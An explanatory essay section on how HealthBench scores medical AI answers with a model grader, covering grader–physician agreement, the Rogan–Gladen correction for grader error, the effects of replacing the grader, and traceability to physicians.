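Arena needs new human votes for every new model, whereas HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses a language model as the grader. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer to each of 5,000 health conversations, and the grader checks whether a system's answer meets them. It can grade any number of systems cheaply, but its grades sometimes differ from a physician's. Calibration in the VIM's sense would mean measuring that difference and using it to correct the scores, but benchmark makers usually only measure how often the grader and physicians agree.

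### From criteria to a score

The 262 physicians came from 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version that the UK AI Security Institute maintains. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. In an example from Inspect Evals, a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles asks about starting insulin. An answer earns points for explaining why she needs insulin (5), how to monitor her safety (7), how to cope with needles (6) and whom to ask about doses (4). It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical.

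The score for one answer is

score = points of all the criteria it meets / sum of the positive points.

An answer that ignores the needles and invents a fact but does everything else right scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22 ≈ 0.36. A system's overall score is the average of its scores over all conversations.

Descriptions of HealthBench differ on how to handle negative scores. Inspect Evals sets the final average to 0 if it is negative, while *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) sets each negative answer score to 0 before averaging. If two answers score −0.4 and 0.6, the first rule gives an average of 0.1 and the second gives 0.3, so a measurement procedure has to specify the rule.

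The whole process is a measuring chain with three links:

| Link | Carried out by | Output | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Physicians | Criteria and points | Missing or contradictory criteria |
| Reading the answer | Grading model | "Met" or "not met" | Wrong verdicts |
| Calculating the indication | Software | Score, such as 0.60 | Different rules for averaging |

OpenAI also published HealthBench Hard, with 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only 34 criteria on which physicians strongly agreed. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, is based on clinicians' real chats, and three or more physicians reviewed each example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). Its makers deliberately over-represented the hardest conversations, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms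 doctors on clinical tasks* reports. For JHealthBench-L, a November 2026 version, physicians and a language model adapted 79 of the original conversations to Japanese healthcare. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues tested 18 models on it in *JHealthBench-L* (2026).

| Version | Grader | Scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | o3 59.8, o1 41.8, GPT-4o 32.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-4.1 | o3 31.6, o1 7.9, GPT-4o 0.0 |
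| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians 59.0, GPT-5.4 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8, physicians 43.7 |
| JHealthBench-L | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 62.7, Claude Opus 5.5 61.3, GPT-6.1-Sol 57.4 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable because the rows use different conversations and, in most cases, different graders. On the original HealthBench, physicians who answered without AI scored only 13%, so meeting the criteria takes much more than physicians usually write. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) still lists HealthBench and HealthBench Professional among the evaluations the company uses.

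### How well the grader and the physicians agree

OpenAI checked the grader by having physicians judge for themselves whether particular answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts, which 186 physicians gave on 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion. The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against these verdicts, which is the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Physicians compared with one another in the same way scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

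That is a modest standard. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though 94% of cases had only two physicians. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 35.4% of cases. Pairs disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives a Krippendorff's alpha of roughly 1 − 0.22/0.354 ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.59 for the raters of WordSim-353.

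Little of the disagreement between physicians comes from some being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians account for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in judging particular cases, but their model has no separate term for the answer, so this remainder also includes differences between good and bad answers that physicians agree about. A 22% disagreement rate implies a within-case variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of the variance.

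Missing information explains a little of the disagreement among physicians. They disagreed in 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or lacked context. Where the medicine was uncertain, they disagreed in 13% of cases, the same rate as where nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing information would probably improve agreement, but some HealthBench conversations are deliberately incomplete, to test whether a system asks for what it needs.

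The check also covers only the 34 consensus criteria. Most of the other criteria each apply to only one conversation, and the grader may make different errors on them. Similarly, testing a thermocouple only between 0 and 100 °C doesn't establish that it is accurate at 800 °C.

Hisada and colleagues tested nine graders on more varied criteria, comparing them with 997 verdicts that physicians had settled after an independent review. The best grader, Qwen3.8-27B, had an F1 of 0.851, and all nine beat the 0.756 that two physicians reached when compared with each other before the verdicts were settled. But a single physician may have been about as reliable as the best grader. Two physicians who each matched the settled verdict 86% of the time, with independent errors, would agree with each other only 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76% of the time, close to the observed 75.6%.

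### Agreement is not yet calibration

The laboratory in the first section calibrated its thermocouple by measuring how voltage depends on temperature and then inverting that relation. An agreement figure can't be inverted like this because it doesn't show the direction of the errors.

Suppose physicians say that an answer meets 50 of 100 criteria. A lenient grader passes all 50 and ten others, while a strict grader passes 40 of the 50 and no others. Both agree with the physicians on 90 criteria and have a macro-F1 of 0.90, but the pass rate is 60% with the lenient grader and 40% with the strict one.

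Most validation of medical graders measures their agreement with physicians but doesn't use the results to correct their scores. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compares its grader with two physicians, obtains a macro-F1 of 0.76 and concludes that the grader "effectively proxies human judgment". *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents summarise clinical evidence, adopts both HealthBench's scoring formula and its macro-F1 check. Hisada and colleagues used their physicians' verdicts to choose a grader, then calculated scores from its uncorrected verdicts. All three teams had the kind of data needed for a correction.

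### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have a standard correction for this problem. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

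Let θ be the share of criteria that the answers really meet, according to physicians. The grader's *sensitivity* q₁ is the share of these that it passes. Its *specificity* q₀ is the share of unmet criteria that it correctly fails. The grader's pass rate p combines correct passes with mistaken ones:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

If the grader passes 60% of criteria, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, then

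θ = (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.4 / 0.7 ≈ 57%.

To check this, suppose the answers really meet 571 of 1,000 criteria. The grader passes 514 of those (90%) and wrongly passes 86 of the other 429 (20%), for a total of 600.

The first equation also shows that an imperfect grader compresses the range of scores. With these error rates, a system that meets 20% of criteria would score 34%, and one that meets 90% would score 83%. The grader's pass rate is correct on average only for a system that meets about 67% of criteria.

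The sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of physicians' verdicts, so they add uncertainty. If m₁ of those verdicts are "met" and m₀ are "not met", and the grader has marked n criteria independently, the standard uncertainty u of the corrected rate is given by

u² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

With n = 1,000 and 100 physician verdicts of each kind, u is about 4 points, so the corrected result is 57% ± 8. The raw 60% is 3 points too high but varies by only about 1.5 points, so it would usually be closer to the truth. The correction is much more useful for the system at 20%, whose raw rate is 14 points too high. Having the model grade more answers wouldn't help much, just as more readings did not reduce the error from the thermocouple's wire.

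A team could also skip the grader and have physicians judge 200 randomly chosen criteria directly. In this example, the uncertainty would be ±7 points, slightly better than with the correction. Lee and colleagues found the same when they tested seven real models as graders, treating votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth. None was accurate enough to beat using the same number of human labels for direct evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, a different set of comparisons.

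Their correction removed most of the bias. For six older models on Chatbot Arena, the corrected win rates were close to the human ones on average, and the 95% intervals contained the human rate at least 95% of the time. But those intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most adjacent models on a leaderboard.

Some researchers already use the correction. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. It would label about 3% of pairs as similar even if none were, so the correction turns a raw rate of 5% into about 2%. The paper assumes that the error rates are the same for all pairs, which it lists as a limitation.

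### When the grader's errors differ between systems

That assumption is especially risky when a benchmark compares systems. Suppose two systems both meet 60% of the criteria, but the second writes more persuasively, so the grader's specificity is 0.8 for the first and only 0.7 for the second. The raw pass rates are 62% and 66%. If a team measured the error rates on the first system and applied them to both, the corrected rates would be 60% and 66%, and the second system's false lead would grow from 4 points to nearly 6.

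Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The table shows the difference when Mistral Large graded their answers.

| Estimate | Gemma minus Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
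| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval did not reflect the error. The last method, PPI++, bases its estimate for each system on the known answers for a sample of that system's responses, and uses the grader only to refine the estimate. It identified the better system but overstated its lead.

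Youden's J, defined as q₀ + q₁ − 1, explains the failure. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large.

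For HealthBench, this would mean collecting physicians' verdicts on answers from every system in the comparison, which would lose much of the saving from using a model. A smaller set of verdicts per system could at least show whether the grader treats some systems differently. The grader's error rates may also vary between criteria. HealthBench adds points instead of counting passes, so often missing the −8 for invented information distorts scores more than missing a criterion worth 2 equally often.

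### Replacing the grader

Inspect Evals uses gpt-4o-mini as its grader where OpenAI used GPT-4.1. The scores for the same systems are:

| System | OpenAI's score | Inspect Evals' score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The order is the same, but low scores rose and high scores fell, as the Rogan–Gladen equation predicts for a less accurate grader. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 2% to 20.5%. The evidence is only suggestive, because four of the runs used 250 conversations and the Gemini model was a newer version.

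Other replacements of the grader have also had large effects. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to grade gpt-oss-120b and reported scores higher than OpenAI's by 6.9 points on HealthBench and 11.6 points on HealthBench Hard. The gap varied by type of criterion, so subtracting a constant could not remove it. *EvidenceAgentBench* cites a test of health conversations in which a new grader changed the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 points.

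Conclusions about which system is better often stay the same when the grader changes. *Health-SCORE* (2026) repeated a HealthBench comparison with o3 instead of GPT-4.1 as the grader and reached the same conclusions. Hisada and colleagues' second grader agreed with their first on 86% of verdicts. When one of their graders marked the same answers against the same criteria twice, it changed 7.3% of its verdicts.

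Under Welty and colleagues' rule, changing the grader creates a new instrument, but the VIM is less strict. A laboratory can replace its voltmeter and still use its old records if it calibrated both voltmeters and corrected their readings. HealthBench's maintainers could do the same by running each new grader on the answers that physicians have already judged, so physicians would not need to judge those answers again. Without such a correction, it is safest to treat scores from a new grader as a new series.

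### Traceability to physicians

VIM entry 2.41 defines a result as traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations relates it to a reference and each calibration contributes to the stated uncertainty. A HealthBench score doesn't meet this definition. OpenAI compared the grader with physicians but did not use the comparison to correct the scores. Inspect Evals calculates confidence intervals that account for the choice of conversations but not for the grader's errors.

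Traceability is still possible when physicians disagree, but someone has to specify the reference. It could be one physician picked at random, the majority of a large panel, or the verdict a panel reaches after discussion. Suppose a grader always matches the majority of a large panel, which says "met" for 80% of criteria, while each individual physician departs from the majority 14% of the time. A team that calibrated this grader against single physicians would measure a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.61, and would "correct" its 80% to 72%. Both figures are right, since the majority says "met" 80% of the time and a random physician would say it 72% of the time. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disputes. Most of the HealthBench data has only two verdicts per case, so when the two physicians disagree there is no majority.

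The criteria are also part of the reference, and the physicians who wrote them sometimes contradicted one another. Hisada and colleagues found one conversation whose criteria both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication. In another, a criterion deducted 8 points for correct first-aid advice. More than a third of the problems the team fixed during quality control came from the original HealthBench rather than from translation or differences between countries.

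Grading also depends on location. In one conversation about chest pain, originally written for Brazil, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told a Japanese user to call 119. It scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under criteria that physicians had adapted to Japan. Any claim that scores are "traceable to physicians" would therefore need to specify the country as well as the panel.

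A grader that applies every criterion exactly as a physician would can still miss a dangerous dose if no physician wrote a criterion about it. This is a problem of validity, and calibrating the grader would not fix it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged answers. Clinicians reviewed a sample, and 80% of their judgements were that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. On HealthBench, the flawed answer got a lower score 31% of the time, the same score 58% of the time and a higher one 11% of the time. Advice to wait when a patient needed care lowered the score 73% of the time, but a wrong dose did so only 20% of the time. On HealthBench Professional, 89% of the pairs tied.
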